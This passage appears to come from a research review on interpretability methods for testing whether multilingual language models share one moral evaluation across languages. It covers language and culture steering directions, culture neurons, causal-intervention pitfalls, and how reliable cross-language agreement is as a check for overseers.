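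### Steering the language

A language direction is the average hidden state over text in one language minus the average over text in another. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests how well such directions control a model's output. It contains 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, which native speakers proofread after machine translation. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B a question in one language and steered it towards answering in another. They measured the share of answers in the intended language (F) and had a second model rate how relevant the answers were (R), then combined the two:

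steering score = 2 × F × R / (F + R)

The score is low if either part is low, so a fluent Hindi answer to the wrong question gets a low score. The table gives scores out of 100 for each method at its best settings.

| Method | Average, 32 languages | Hindi | Swahili | Tibetan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference direction | 84.5 | 90.5 | 49.8 | 8.5 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 93.2 | 52.7 | 7.6 |
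| Instruction in English to answer in the language | 67.7 | 52.5 | 83.8 | 33.5 |
| Probe direction | 48.6 | 13.4 | 8.4 | 5.6 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 42.3 | 53.8 | 6.2 | 6.1 |

The simplest method did best on average. It works well for Hindi but hardly works for Tibetan, so if a Tibetan language direction left a moral verdict unchanged, the direction most likely failed. One of the benchmark's questions is whether humanity has a moral obligation to explore space, but the scores measure only the language and relevance of the answer, not which side it took.

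Several measurements place the language information in the later part of this 32-layer model. The directions for different languages are least alike in layers 22 to 32, and language-specific neurons cluster in layers 24 to 28. Probes could already identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14, about where Qian and Scherrer saw the output switch to English. Steering in early layers worked at low strength but garbled the text at high strength, while steering in later layers needed more strength but didn't garble the text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) argues that steering works best at depths that balance the structure that languages share with the information that tells them apart.

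Harrasse and colleagues offer an explanation for the role of the late layers. They used cross-layer transcoders, which break down the computation of a model's neuron blocks into features, much as a sparse autoencoder breaks down a hidden state. They found shared features in the middle layers and features that tended to favour one language in the first and last layers. The output language depended largely on a few very active features in the final layers, which received the language's identity from the early layers. By intervening on these features, they suppressed one language and substituted another.

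If moral prompts work the same way, changing those late features would only translate the verdict, so it would not show whether language affects judgment. To test that, researchers have to add the language direction before the model evaluates the case, at a strength that leaves the text intact.

The direction also depends on the text used to build it. *CLaS-Bench* took its averages from a large multilingual collection of web text. Hindi web pages discuss Indian places, festivals and politics more often than English ones do, so the average Hindi state probably encodes some information about India as well as the language. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) instead used translations of the same sentences in every language, which removes most of the difference in topic.

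They then added these language directions while models answered questions about everyday life in particular countries, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch. Accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points in the best cases and fell in others, and the average gain for any one configuration stayed under half a point. Random vectors had effects near zero, while the language directions had somewhat larger effects, both positive and negative. So a language direction does not reliably supply cultural knowledge. But the questions already named the country, which left the direction little to add. It might matter more when a prompt doesn't specify a society, which is true of many moral dilemmas.

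### Steering the assumed society

Veselovsky and colleagues varied language and society independently. They asked multiple-choice questions in English and in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali, with or without a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Some questions asked for a likely name or city, and others tested cultural facts. Models chose the local answer much more often when an English prompt stated the country than when a prompt was in the local language but didn't state the country. The gap was usually above 10 percentage points and reached 68 for Bengali in the model Aya 8B. It became much smaller when the researchers put a single local word, such as a dish or a currency, before the question.

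That last result is a reason for caution when writing moral scenarios, because small details can indicate a society. A price in rupees does so in a Hindi version of the medicine case, as does a thief named Rajesh in an English version.

To find where the model uses this information, the researchers patched Gemma 2 9B by copying the last-token state from a source run into a target run. The target run was an English prompt of the form "A common name here is (1) George, (2) Sergey", which the model completes with 1. The source run was the Russian translation with the options labelled A and B. Copying the state from an early layer changed nothing, and copying it from a late layer made the model print the source run's letter. Copying it from about layers 23 to 30 of 42 made the model more likely to answer 2, the target run's label for the Russian name. The copied state had therefore carried a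 preference for the local answer rather than the answer itself. The effect at these layers was stronger when the source prompt stated the country.

They also built a culture direction by taking the average state with the country stated and subtracting the average state without it. The table shows the share of local answers in Gemma 2 9B.

| Questions | Language only | Direction from English prompts | Direction from translated prompts | Direction from translated name questions only | Country stated |
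|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Cities | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Facts, existing benchmark | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Facts, model-written | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.79 |

A direction from English prompts worked on prompts in other languages, and a direction from questions about names also worked on cities and facts. These results fit the hypothesis of different inputs, which requires a signal for the assumed society that later layers use in the same way whatever the language. A direction made by subtracting English prompts from their Russian translations, with no country stated in either, worked less well, so the difference between two languages is not the same as the difference between two societies.

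Part of the culture direction may not be specific to any country. Veselovsky and colleagues averaged the directions for all countries but one and tested the result on the one they had left out. For Russia, the average raised the share of local answers from 0.55 to 0.69, while Russia's own direction raised it to 0.74. One option was always American in this test, but the improvement was similar in a version with options from several countries, which suggests that the average does more than steer the model away from the American answer. The model may therefore have a general signal for answering as a local would, and the prompt's language may determine which country's locals it follows. In a moral run, such a signal could lead the model to adopt Indian assumptions when prompted in Hindi.

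*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) combined sparse autoencoder features into one vector per culture and reached a similar result. Steering with these vectors brought out rarer cultural concepts than prompting alone did. None of this work tested moral verdicts, and knowing that a name is common in Russia is simpler than knowing what Russians think a son owes his mother.

### Neurons for language and neurons for culture

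Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that respond to one culture but not to its language. They ran Wikipedia text in six languages through four models and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. They labelled the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, meaning those whose activity was most concentrated in particular languages, as language-specific. Then they did the same with proverbs, survey answers, poetry and other cultural material from six cultures, using 10 million tokens per culture, and removed the language-specific neurons from the resulting list.

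On average, 56.7% of the culture-specific neurons remained. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching these off worsened the model's predictions of text from the corresponding culture about 76% as much as switching off all the culture neurons did. Predictions of text from other cultures got only slightly worse, and switching off the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

This is evidence that the two signals are partly separable, but the 56.7% depends on the cut-off. A neuron just outside the 1% for language counts as purely cultural even if it responds strongly to the language. Language and culture also tended to vary together in the cultural texts. A survey item about family, for example, became the German sentence "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" (family is important in my life). A neuron that responds to colloquial or literary German, which is rare on Wikipedia, could be mistaken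 for a neuron for German culture. Texts describing Indian culture in English and American culture in Hindi would separate the two better.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by their effect on the answer instead of by their activity. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the gradient of the correct answer's probability, which estimates how far the probability would fall without that neuron. They then excluded neurons that respond only to country names, using reading questions such as one about a man who applies for internships in two countries and hears back from one. Fewer than 1% of neurons remained. Masking them lowered scores on cultural benchmarks, including tests of etiquette and values, by up to 30% but barely affected scores on general language tasks.

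Namazifard and Galke found culture neurons mainly in the upper layers and none that served every culture, whereas Yamamoto and colleagues found neurons that served cultures in general, in the shallow to middle layers. Their different methods probably explain much of this disagreement, because a neuron that is active on Persian poetry need not help the model answer a question about Iran. For a moral test, neurons that affect the answer matter more than neurons that are merely active on cultural text, since a verdict can depend only on the former. The control for country names also matters, because a direction built from prompts with and without the word "India" could encode little more than the word.

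### When one signal moves the other

Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*, found that pushing a model's internal states towards English can worsen its answers to local questions, such as "What is the emergency number?", whose right answer depends on where the person asking lives. They took such questions in six languages and removed any mention of the country, so the model had to infer it from the language. Steering Gemma 3 12B towards English improved its answers to academic questions, which have the same answer everywhere, by 0.3 points on average, but made its answers to the local questions worse. Two training methods that pull the languages' internal states together raised academic scores more and lowered local scores more, in one case by 3.4 points on the local questions.

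Some of the lost answers were still in the model. After one kind of multilingual training, accuracy on the local questions was 46.9%. It fell to 46.5% with the English direction and rose to 48.1% with a culture direction built by Veselovsky and colleagues' method. These changes are small, but they affect how researchers should interpret the earlier experiments. An English direction or English donor state that makes a Hindi verdict match the English one may have replaced Indian assumptions with American ones, in which case the intervention itself produced the agreement.

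The English direction and the culture direction were closely aligned in the shallower layers and nearly perpendicular in the deeper ones, especially around layer 28 of 48. The English direction worked best at layer 20 and the culture direction at layer 28. Adding both, each at its best layer, gave better results on both kinds of question than adding either alone.

Culture is also not a single quantity. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, worked with two axes that sociologists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional to secular values, the other from concern with survival to self-expression. The researchers turned survey questions into dilemmas with two options, for instance whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones. They built a steering direction for each axis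 and measured how far it also moved the model along the other:

entanglement ratio = |shift on the other axis| / |shift on the intended axis|

A ratio of 0 means the direction moved only what it should, and 1 means it moved both axes equally.

| Model | Direction alone | Direction plus a description of the country |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.81 | 0.74 |

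Pushing the models towards secular values also moved them about three quarters as far along the other axis. Dang and colleagues note that the two axes are correlated across real countries (r = 0.474), and the models may have learned this. That correlation would predict a ratio of about 0.47 if both axes were in standard units. The models' higher ratios suggest that they link the axes more tightly than countries do, though the comparison is rough because the coordinates were not standardised. Either way, a direction from "India" to "United States" will combine many values, so we can't tell which of them changed a verdict.

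### A two-by-two moral test

The design that separates language from society has four cells. Researchers write the same dilemma in English and in Hindi and set each version explicitly in the United States or in India. They score the verdict as before, with balanced letters and several paraphrases. In an invented example, the scores are:

| | Set in the United States | Set in India |
|---|---|---|
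| English prompt | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Hindi prompt | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The culture effect is the average change from India to the United States within a language, and the language effect is the average change from Hindi to English within a society:

culture effect = ½ × [(1.0 − 0.2) + (0.9 − 0.1)] = 0.8

language effect = ½ × [(1.0 − 0.9) + (0.2 − 0.1)] = 0.1

interaction = (1.0 − 0.2) − (0.9 − 0.1) = 0

A study that compared only English prompts about America with Hindi prompts about India would find a gap of 0.9 and might attribute it to language. In the grid, 0.8 of that gap comes from changing the society. The remaining 0.1 could come from a change of wording, so it is evidence of a language effect only if it exceeds the spread between paraphrases. The interaction is zero because changing the society has the same effect in both languages.

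Suppose the researchers also run the dilemma with no society stated, and the scores are 0.9 in English and 0.2 in Hindi. The gap between languages is 0.7 when the prompt leaves out the society and 0.1 when it states one, so most of the effect of language came from the society that the language suggested. If the gap had been 0.1 in both conditions, the Hindi prompt would not have suggested India, just as Japanese did not suggest green pumpkins.

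An interaction between language and society would be harder to interpret. If the Hindi–US score were 0.3 instead of 0.9, changing the society would shift the score by 0.8 in English but only 0.2 in Hindi. The model might assume an Indian setting in Hindi regardless of what the prompt states, or it might have a Hindi evaluator that gives little weight to the society. Factual questions about the setting can distinguish these two explanations. If the model answers that the family in the Hindi–US version pays in rupees, it has missed the American setting.

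A prompt can name a country as the setting of a dilemma or as the standard for judging it, and researchers should test the two separately. "The family lives in India" changes the likely facts, such as pensions and the price of medicine. "Judge this as most people in India would" changes the norms, and the model has to predict Indians' judgment instead of giving its own. When the country is the setting, researchers should spell out the important facts in one version of each case to see whether the culture effect remains.

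### What grids of this kind have found

Researchers have run such grids on surveys of values, though not with interventions on the network. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models, half Chinese and half American, a questionnaire on moral foundations and 19 survey items on how justifiable acts such as divorce or euthanasia are. They wrote the prompts in English or Chinese, and either told the model it was American, told it that it was Chinese, or gave it no nationality. They then measured how closely each model's pattern of ratings resembled those of thousands of Chinese and American respondents, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

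| Change | Moral foundations questionnaire | Items on justifiable acts |
|---|---|---|
| Survey language matches the respondents | +0.017 | +0.042 |
| Model's assigned nationality matches the respondents | +0.014 | +0.038 |
| Extra gain when both match | +0.003 | +0.006 |

The effects of language and nationality were both small, similar in size, and nearly additive. On the items about justifiable acts, the models resembled Americans more than Chinese people by about 0.30, several times the shift either change could produce. However, a Chinese prompt could change many ratings without making them more like those of Chinese people, and the measure would hardly register it. The results therefore don't show that language and nationality barely affected the models' answers.

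Two studies from September 2026 found less tidy patterns. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the answers of a system called JEV on a scale from 0 (its answers with American personas) to 1 (its answers with Saudi personas). With no persona, the answers were close to the American end in 15 of 16 combinations of set-up and language. In the sixteenth, which asked in Arabic about an unnamed third person, they were at 0.53. JEV seems to have taken Arabic as a sign of an Arab respondent only under that wording. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) crossed four societies with four languages and had models predict how people in each society would rate everyday behaviour. Prompts in languages other than English sometimes made the models separate the societies more sharply, but not consistently more accurately. A moral grid may therefore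 show an interaction between language and culture, and a larger culture effect in Hindi would not mean that the model knows Indian norms better in Hindi.

### From the grid to the network

The grid alone can't show whether the evaluation is shared, because two separate evaluators that had both learned about India and America would give the same four scores. It can help locate the source of a gap, which interventions can then test. Researchers can take the Hindi dilemma with no society stated, which scored 0.2, and add a culture direction from India to the United States. If the gap came from assumptions about the society, the score should rise towards 0.9, the score for a Hindi prompt about America. Adding a language direction from Hindi to English instead should raise it by only about 0.1.

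The culture direction should come from questions about names and cities rather than from the moral cases themselves. In the example, the model approves of the American versions more, so the difference between American and Indian states would include approval, and adding it would make any verdict more favorable. Veselovsky and colleagues' results suggest that a direction from questions about names and cities will work on other tasks.

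A grid of these neutral questions, in both languages and about both countries, yields both directions:

culture direction = ½ × [(English, US − English, India) + (Hindi, US − Hindi, India)]

language direction = ½ × [(English, US − Hindi, US) + (English, India − Hindi, India)]

Each entry is the average hidden state for that cell. Every difference in the first line compares two prompts in the same language, so the language cancels, while every difference in the second line compares two prompts about the same country.

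### How entangled directions spoil the reading

Directions from less balanced material can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for society and one for language. Moving one unit from India to the United States raises the verdict score by 0.8, and moving one unit from Hindi to English raises it by 0.1, as in the grid. A clean language direction is (0, 1). A language direction from ordinary web text might be (0.6, 1), because English web text is more about America. Adding it changes the score by

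0.6 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.1 = 0.58

The researchers would report a language effect almost six times too large, and might conclude that the model judges differently in English and Hindi.

The obvious repair is to subtract from the language direction whatever part of it lies along the culture direction. With a clean culture direction, (1, 0), this leaves (0, 1) and the correct effect of 0.1. But the culture direction may be contaminated too, for example if stating "India" also moves the state towards Hindi. If it is (1, 0.5), the subtraction leaves (−0.28, 0.56), and the measured language effect becomes

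−0.28 × 0.8 + 0.56 × 0.1 = −0.17

English now appears to make the model slightly stricter. Balancing the material is safer than correcting the directions afterwards, but it can also fail if a Hindi prompt that names the United States still partly suggests India.

Researchers can check for this before they look at verdicts. They can add the culture direction and ask the model which country the family lives in, then separately have it write a sentence to see which language it uses. A clean culture direction changes only the country, and a clean language direction changes only the language. The entanglement ratio of Dang and colleagues suits this check if each change is expressed as a share of the largest possible change. Random vectors of the same length again give the noise level.

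The layers where the language and culture signals separate best may be layers where much of the moral verdict has already formed. In Han, Agrawal and Briakou's model, the two directions were closest to perpendicular at layer 28 of 48, 58% of the way through the network. In Liga and colleagues' models, the English moral verdict had reached half its final strength between 53% and 67% of the way through. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differed, but steering at such a layer could leave the verdict unchanged even if the assumed society had shaped it earlier. Researchers therefore need to add both directions at each layer and compare the results with the check on country and language at the same layer.

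## Deciding what the results establish

Suppose every one of these tests on one model favours shared evaluation. Hindi states change English verdicts, an English direction steers Hindi verdicts, and removing the English verdict subspace ruins verdicts in both languages. A sceptic could still argue that the interventions created the measured effects, or that the effects are real but reveal little about how the model judges.

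### States the model never produces

An intervention shows how a model works only if the altered hidden state resembles those the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that altered states often don't. They tested patching along a mean difference, sparse autoencoder reconstructions and a variant of distributed alignment search, and all three pushed states away from the natural ones.

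Replacing part of a Hindi state with part of an English one can produce a state the model would not produce naturally. Suppose the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, with one state at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of the first state with the second coordinate of the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. Copying a whole state avoids this problem because the model did produce that vector, although never next to the other tokens of the target run.

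Grant and colleagues do not dismiss such experiments, because a shift is harmless if the later layers ignore it. A shift is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs don't use, since the model can then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. The harm also depends on the experiment's purpose. A developer who only wants to control Hindi verdicts can use such a pathway, but activating it undermines the claim that the model normally uses the shared components to make Hindi judgments.

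Measuring how far an altered state lies from natural ones does not reveal which interventions succeed through pathways the model does not normally use. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four models with up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway lay closer to the natural states than genuine successes did, by two common distance measures. A better test kept later neurons within the range they show in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared.

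When Liu and Chen applied this test to the unmodified models, no successful copy of a whole state depended on out-of-range activity. This is reassuring for the copying experiments, but the test misses some false successes. It caught 80 to 94% of them on planted pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range, and at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural. It also did not cover attention heads.

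### Directions that do more than the whole state

Intervening on a trained direction is more likely to mislead than copying the whole hidden state. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain how changing a direction can change a model's output even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first records whether the case mentions a child, and no later component reads it. The second is 0 in every natural run, but changing it would change the verdict. An approved case has the state (2, 0) and a condemned one has (0, 0).

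Copying the whole approved state into the condemned run gives (2, 0). The second coordinate is still 0, so the verdict stays the same. Swapping only the part along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 has a different effect. The approved state has a component of √2 along the diagonal and the condemned state has none, so the swap adds √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). The second coordinate becomes 1, and the verdict changes. A search that rewards changed verdicts would select this diagonal as the direction that holds the verdict.

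Makelov and colleagues argue that this is less likely in the residual stream, where most cross-language tests take place, than inside a neuron block. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such effects can be evidence of real structure in the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) leave that dispute open in *Whose Effect Is It?* and offer a measurement. Copying the whole state involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself passes on at that point. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have an opposite effect. In the example, swapping along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, would move the second coordinate to −1, and the two effects cancel.

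Trained directions commonly have larger effects than whole-state copies in the residual stream too. In a small Qwen model that judged a film review, a trained direction at one word in layer 10 moved the answer 86% as far as switching the entire review did, while copying the whole state there moved it about 10% as far. Training the direction to match the effect of the whole-state copy, instead of rewarding ever larger effects, removed most of the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite Konrad and colleagues, who found that a probe could read moral framing from a pretrained model's states, but the framing had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts. In such a model, a trained direction could move verdicts that a whole-state copy would not change.

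A high transfer ratio can therefore mislead. In an invented example, swapping along an English-trained direction between two Hindi runs moves the verdict score by 1.8, and swapping along a Hindi-trained direction moves it by 2.0, so the ratio is 0.9. But if copying the whole state between the same runs moves the score by only 0.6, at least two thirds of each effect is excess, and the ratio may be high only because both searches found the same shortcut. Directions computed from a difference of averages are safer because they aren't trained to produce a larger effect. In most of Tanyel and Ayvaz's tasks, these directions had nearly the same effect as copying the whole state.

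### Searches that can fit anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under mild assumptions there is always a map that aligns a given network with a given algorithm. Distributed alignment search normally restricts the map to a rotation of the hidden state, but Sutter and colleagues used a neural network instead. They tested language models on completing sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to". The flexible map matched the models perfectly to an algorithm for this task, even when the models had random weights and could not do the task. With such a map, a team could confirm a shared moral evaluator in a model that had learned nothing, or confirm two separate evaluators in the same model.

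Restricting the map to rotations helps guard against success that comes from the search rather than the model. As a model learned the task, the success of linear maps followed the model's own performance fairly closely, whereas the most flexible maps succeeded from the start. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so the restriction is not enough on its own. Testing on new material is a stronger safeguard. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. Researchers studying moral judgment could learn the rotation from English cases about theft and test it on Hindi cases about broken promises. They could also repeat the search on a copy of the model with random weights, where any success must come from the search.

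Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, used several of these defences for a similar claim about sharing. They gave models texts in which a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, in someone's belief or in the past. They trained a small subspace to switch which colour the model reports for one type of context, then used it on the other types. It worked much better than random subspaces in three model families. A subspace that only fitted its training items probably would not do this. Steele and colleagues claim only that the contexts share a router, the part that selects which context to read from, and not that they share the whole mechanism. A successful moral test would support a similarly limited claim, because it too would concern one part of the computation.

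### When an intervention finds nothing

Failed interventions can also mislead. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and others on backup components, which are dormant in ordinary runs but become active when researchers remove an earlier component. If a team removes the attention heads that produce English verdicts and the Hindi verdicts hardly change, the model may still normally use those heads for Hindi, with backups taking over when they are removed.

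To check whether later components compensate for the removed heads, researchers can record those components' outputs in an unmodified Hindi run and hold them at those values during the removal. In an invented example, the gap between approved and condemned Hindi cases is 4.0. Removing the English heads reduces it to 3.6, or to 1.5 if the later components are held fixed. The heads therefore supplied 2.5 of the gap directly, and the later components restored 2.1 in the ordinary removal. This method creates a combination of states that the model never produces, so the first objection applies here too. It also misses whatever the heads contribute through the later components.

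A search for a common direction can also fail because the model stores the information in a form that linear methods cannot detect. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) trained linear probes to reconstruct how people classify cases across ten moral categories. In the best model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the probes explained at most 26% of the variation in new cases. If researchers find no shared direction for loyalty in English and Hindi, the method may be unable to detect loyalty in either language. They first need to show that it works within each one. A more flexible map would not solve this, because it could succeed even on a random network.

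### The same site with different algorithms

Even a genuine shared site can hide different computations. Suppose a model treats a theft as acceptable if the need is urgent and there is no other way to meet it, or if the owner would consent:

(urgent and no other way) or consent

This formula gives the same verdict in every case:

(urgent or consent) and (no other way or consent)

The model could use the first formula in English and the second in Hindi, then store the verdict in the same place. Copying the finished verdict from either language to the other would then work perfectly, even though the intermediate steps differ. Only the first formula combines urgency and the lack of alternatives before bringing in consent.

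Li and colleagues faced this choice with a small network they had trained on a formula of this shape. They began with the final answer, found places in the network where it seemed to be present for only some inputs, and used the pattern of inputs where it failed to identify the missing intermediate variable. Repeating this step showed that the network used the first form. For moral verdicts, researchers would need to swap an intermediate quantity such as urgency between the languages and check whether the verdict changes as the formula predicts.

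Whether two computations count as the same depends on the level at which we describe them. A model could use the same attention heads for two languages but different neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* against assuming that a network has one correct division into parts. If we want to know whether agreement between languages is a check on the model's judgment, the level that matters is the one at which faults arise. Components that fail together in English and Hindi then count as shared, even if they differ in finer detail.

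Williams and colleagues also distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal state that carries information, from its content, which is what that state represents. In the bilingual arithmetic networks that Riemenschneider and Frank studied, the two languages shared a vehicle but not its content, since they used the same subspace and arranged the numbers in it differently.

### Sharing that holds for some dilemmas

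Li and colleagues' sorting procedure can test whether a model shares its evaluation across languages for only some dilemmas, but one of their results shows how easily a group of inputs can look better than it is. They studied a subspace of Llama 3.1 8B that another method had trained to hold the language spoken in a given city. Swaps along it gave the right answer only 14.3% of the time. When they sorted the cities, swaps succeeded about 98% of the time within the English-speaking group and within the Spanish-speaking group, but usually failed between languages.

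The 98% means little because two English-speaking cities have the same answer. Swapping them should change nothing, so an intervention with no effect would also pass. Swapping two approved moral cases has the same problem, since they share a verdict. A group of dilemmas is evidence of shared evaluation only if it contains approved and condemned cases in both languages and swaps between them change the verdicts as predicted.

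A more informative case tested Gemma 2 2B on retrieving an item from a list of ten groups, such as who filled a cup with beer. The hypothesis that the model finds the item by its position held near the start and end of the list but failed in the middle. A classifier trained on the model's sparse autoencoder features could predict where the hypothesis would hold for new prompts, and swaps among the prompts it selected succeeded 98% of the time. A similar classifier could estimate whether the model makes a single judgment of a new dilemma for both English and Hindi.

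The procedure depends on the researchers' starting hypothesis, and Li and colleagues expect it to be harder when several variables interact. Dilemmas have no agreed answer key, so a moral study would also have to select cases by whether the model's verdict stays the same across paraphrases rather than whether it is correct.

### Same verdict, same computation, same grounds

A model gives the same verdict in two languages if it approves of an act in both or condemns it in both. It uses the same computation if the same internal components produce both verdicts. It judges on the same grounds if both verdicts depend on the same considerations, such as the child's illness or the loss to the pharmacist.

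The same verdict, the same grounds and a shared evaluator can each occur without the others. A shared evaluator can reach opposite verdicts if the Hindi prompt makes it assume a different society. Separate evaluators can rely on the same grounds because they learned from similar texts. A model can also approve of stealing medicine for a child in both languages, but in English because the child is dying and in Hindi because the medicine is overpriced, even if one shared component adds up the considerations in both.

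The easiest way to test the grounds for a verdict is to change one fact at a time. In an invented example, replacing the dying child with one who has a mild cold lowers the English verdict score by 1.8 and the Hindi score by 0.3. The verdicts may have matched before the change, but the severity of the illness mattered much more in English. This test requires no access to the model's internals. Interventions on those internals can then show whether a representation of severity copied from an English run has the same effect in a Hindi run as it does in English.

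A model's written reasons are a less direct guide. Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, questions in seven languages on academic subjects, common sense and science. They compared the reasoning only where a model had answered correctly in both languages. The responses were similar as whole texts, but many differed in the content or order of their steps. Of the pairs in the top quarter for overall similarity, 52 to 67% were outside the top quarter for step-by-step similarity.

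Some of this variation occurs within one language, so Sun and colleagues also reworded questions in English for two of the models. For 272 of 337 questions, the two English explanations matched each other better than an English explanation matched those in other languages. The questions were not moral, and the researchers make no claim about the computation that produced the explanations. Whether a model's written reasons differ or agree across languages therefore doesn't establish whether it makes one evaluation or a separate one in each language.

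Evidence from inside models running in English also suggests that copying approval from English to Hindi might not copy the English reasons for it. In three models, Shi found that the direction for the verdict was nearly perpendicular to the direction for whether the question stressed rules or consequences, although wording may explain part of the second direction.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
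|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both languages | Matching verdict scores across paraphrases and option orders | One prompt per language |
| Same format for the verdict | Copies and directions work both ways, beat the control donors and random directions, and do not exceed the whole-state copy | Similar directions, or a trained direction with a large effect |
| Same computation | Removing the components that produce English verdicts does similar damage in Hindi, with backups checked; intermediate quantities can be swapped | A successful copy in late layers |
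| Separate computations | Removing each language's components damages only that language, and every method works within each language | A failed copy or a failed linear search |
| Sharing for one kind of dilemma | Successful swaps in a group with both verdicts in both languages | A high average, or a group with only one verdict |
| Same grounds | Changing one fact at a time has similar effects in both languages | Similar written reasons |
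| The verdict is right | Moral argument or a standard from outside the model | Any of the results above |

### From small models to frontier models

Most of the methods have been tried only on small open-weight models. Liu and Chen's largest model had 7 billion parameters, and Tanyel and Ayvaz's largest had 32 billion and no instruction training. Steele and colleagues checked frontier models only through their answers. When a company keeps a model's weights closed, outsiders can compare its verdicts and written reasoning, but only the company can copy or remove its hidden states.

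Trained searches may also be less trustworthy in larger models. When Liu and Chen trained directions for subject–verb agreement in models with easily detected planted pathways, at most 7% of the successes in GPT-2 small depended mainly on those pathways, compared with 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5 7B. The models differ in more than size, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the problem to shrink in frontier models.

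Long reasoning changes what the tests measure, because the model may spread its evaluation over thousands of words. If a frontier model reasons in English about a Hindi dilemma, the shared route is partly visible in the transcript. If it reasons in Hindi, it could use a shared evaluator at every step and still reach a different conclusion than it would in English, because an early difference in the text affects everything that follows. Finding a shared evaluator in a small model that answers immediately would make one more likely in a larger model, but would not show that the larger model's final verdicts agree across languages.

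A model's stated moral verdict may also be separate from the one that guides its actions, and the tests described here measure only the stated verdict. Steele and colleagues found a similar split in a task where an object's colour determined who should receive it. Different subspaces controlled the colour the model reported and the colour it used to apply the rule.

### What an overseer may infer

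An overseer who asks for a verdict in two languages wants to know how often the two are wrong together. Suppose each is wrong with probability p, and the errors have correlation r. With two possible verdicts,

P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

P(agree) = 1 − 2 × (p − P(both wrong))

and the probability that an agreed verdict is wrong is the first divided by the second. With p = 0.1, as in the opening example, a partial correlation falls between the two extremes described there:

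| Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Agreed verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 (same errors) | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If a language model makes one moral judgment for all languages, its errors in different languages tend to be strongly correlated, although different inputs can weaken the correlation. Separate judgments in each language still have correlated errors because they share training data. With a correlation of 0.5, agreement between two separate judgments reduces the risk of error by less than half.

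If sharing varies by topic, so does the reliability of an agreed verdict. Suppose the model evaluates 60% of an overseer's cases with one shared computation and the rest with two independent ones. An agreed verdict is wrong 10% of the time in the first group and 1.2% of the time in the second. The overall rate of 6.9% is too low for the first group and too high for the second, so the overseer needs to know which group a new case belongs to.

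For cases with agreed answers, an overseer can measure the correlation between languages by counting shared errors, without looking inside the model. The internal tests matter most for contested dilemmas, where nobody can count errors. If the tests find evidence of a shared evaluation in those cases, the overseer has reason to treat the answer in the second language as a repeat of the first rather than as a second opinion.

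Comparing the written reasoning behind matching answers can help reviewers decide which ones to check. In Sun and colleagues' data, 225 pairs of responses agreed on a wrong answer and 11,176 agreed on the correct one. The quarter of pairs with the least similar reasoning contained 44% of the shared errors, against the 25% expected by chance. Much of this link arose because harder questions produced both more varied reasoning and more errors. Reviewers who can check only some of the pairs can start with those whose reasoning differs most, but the difference cannot identify individual errors.

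None of these results shows that a verdict is right. A model could condemn a harmless custom in every language, whether it uses one shared computation or several with the same prejudice. If its verdicts differ between languages, the overseer can at least conclude that they depend on something about the language or the assumed setting. Asking the model which country and facts it assumed may reveal what.

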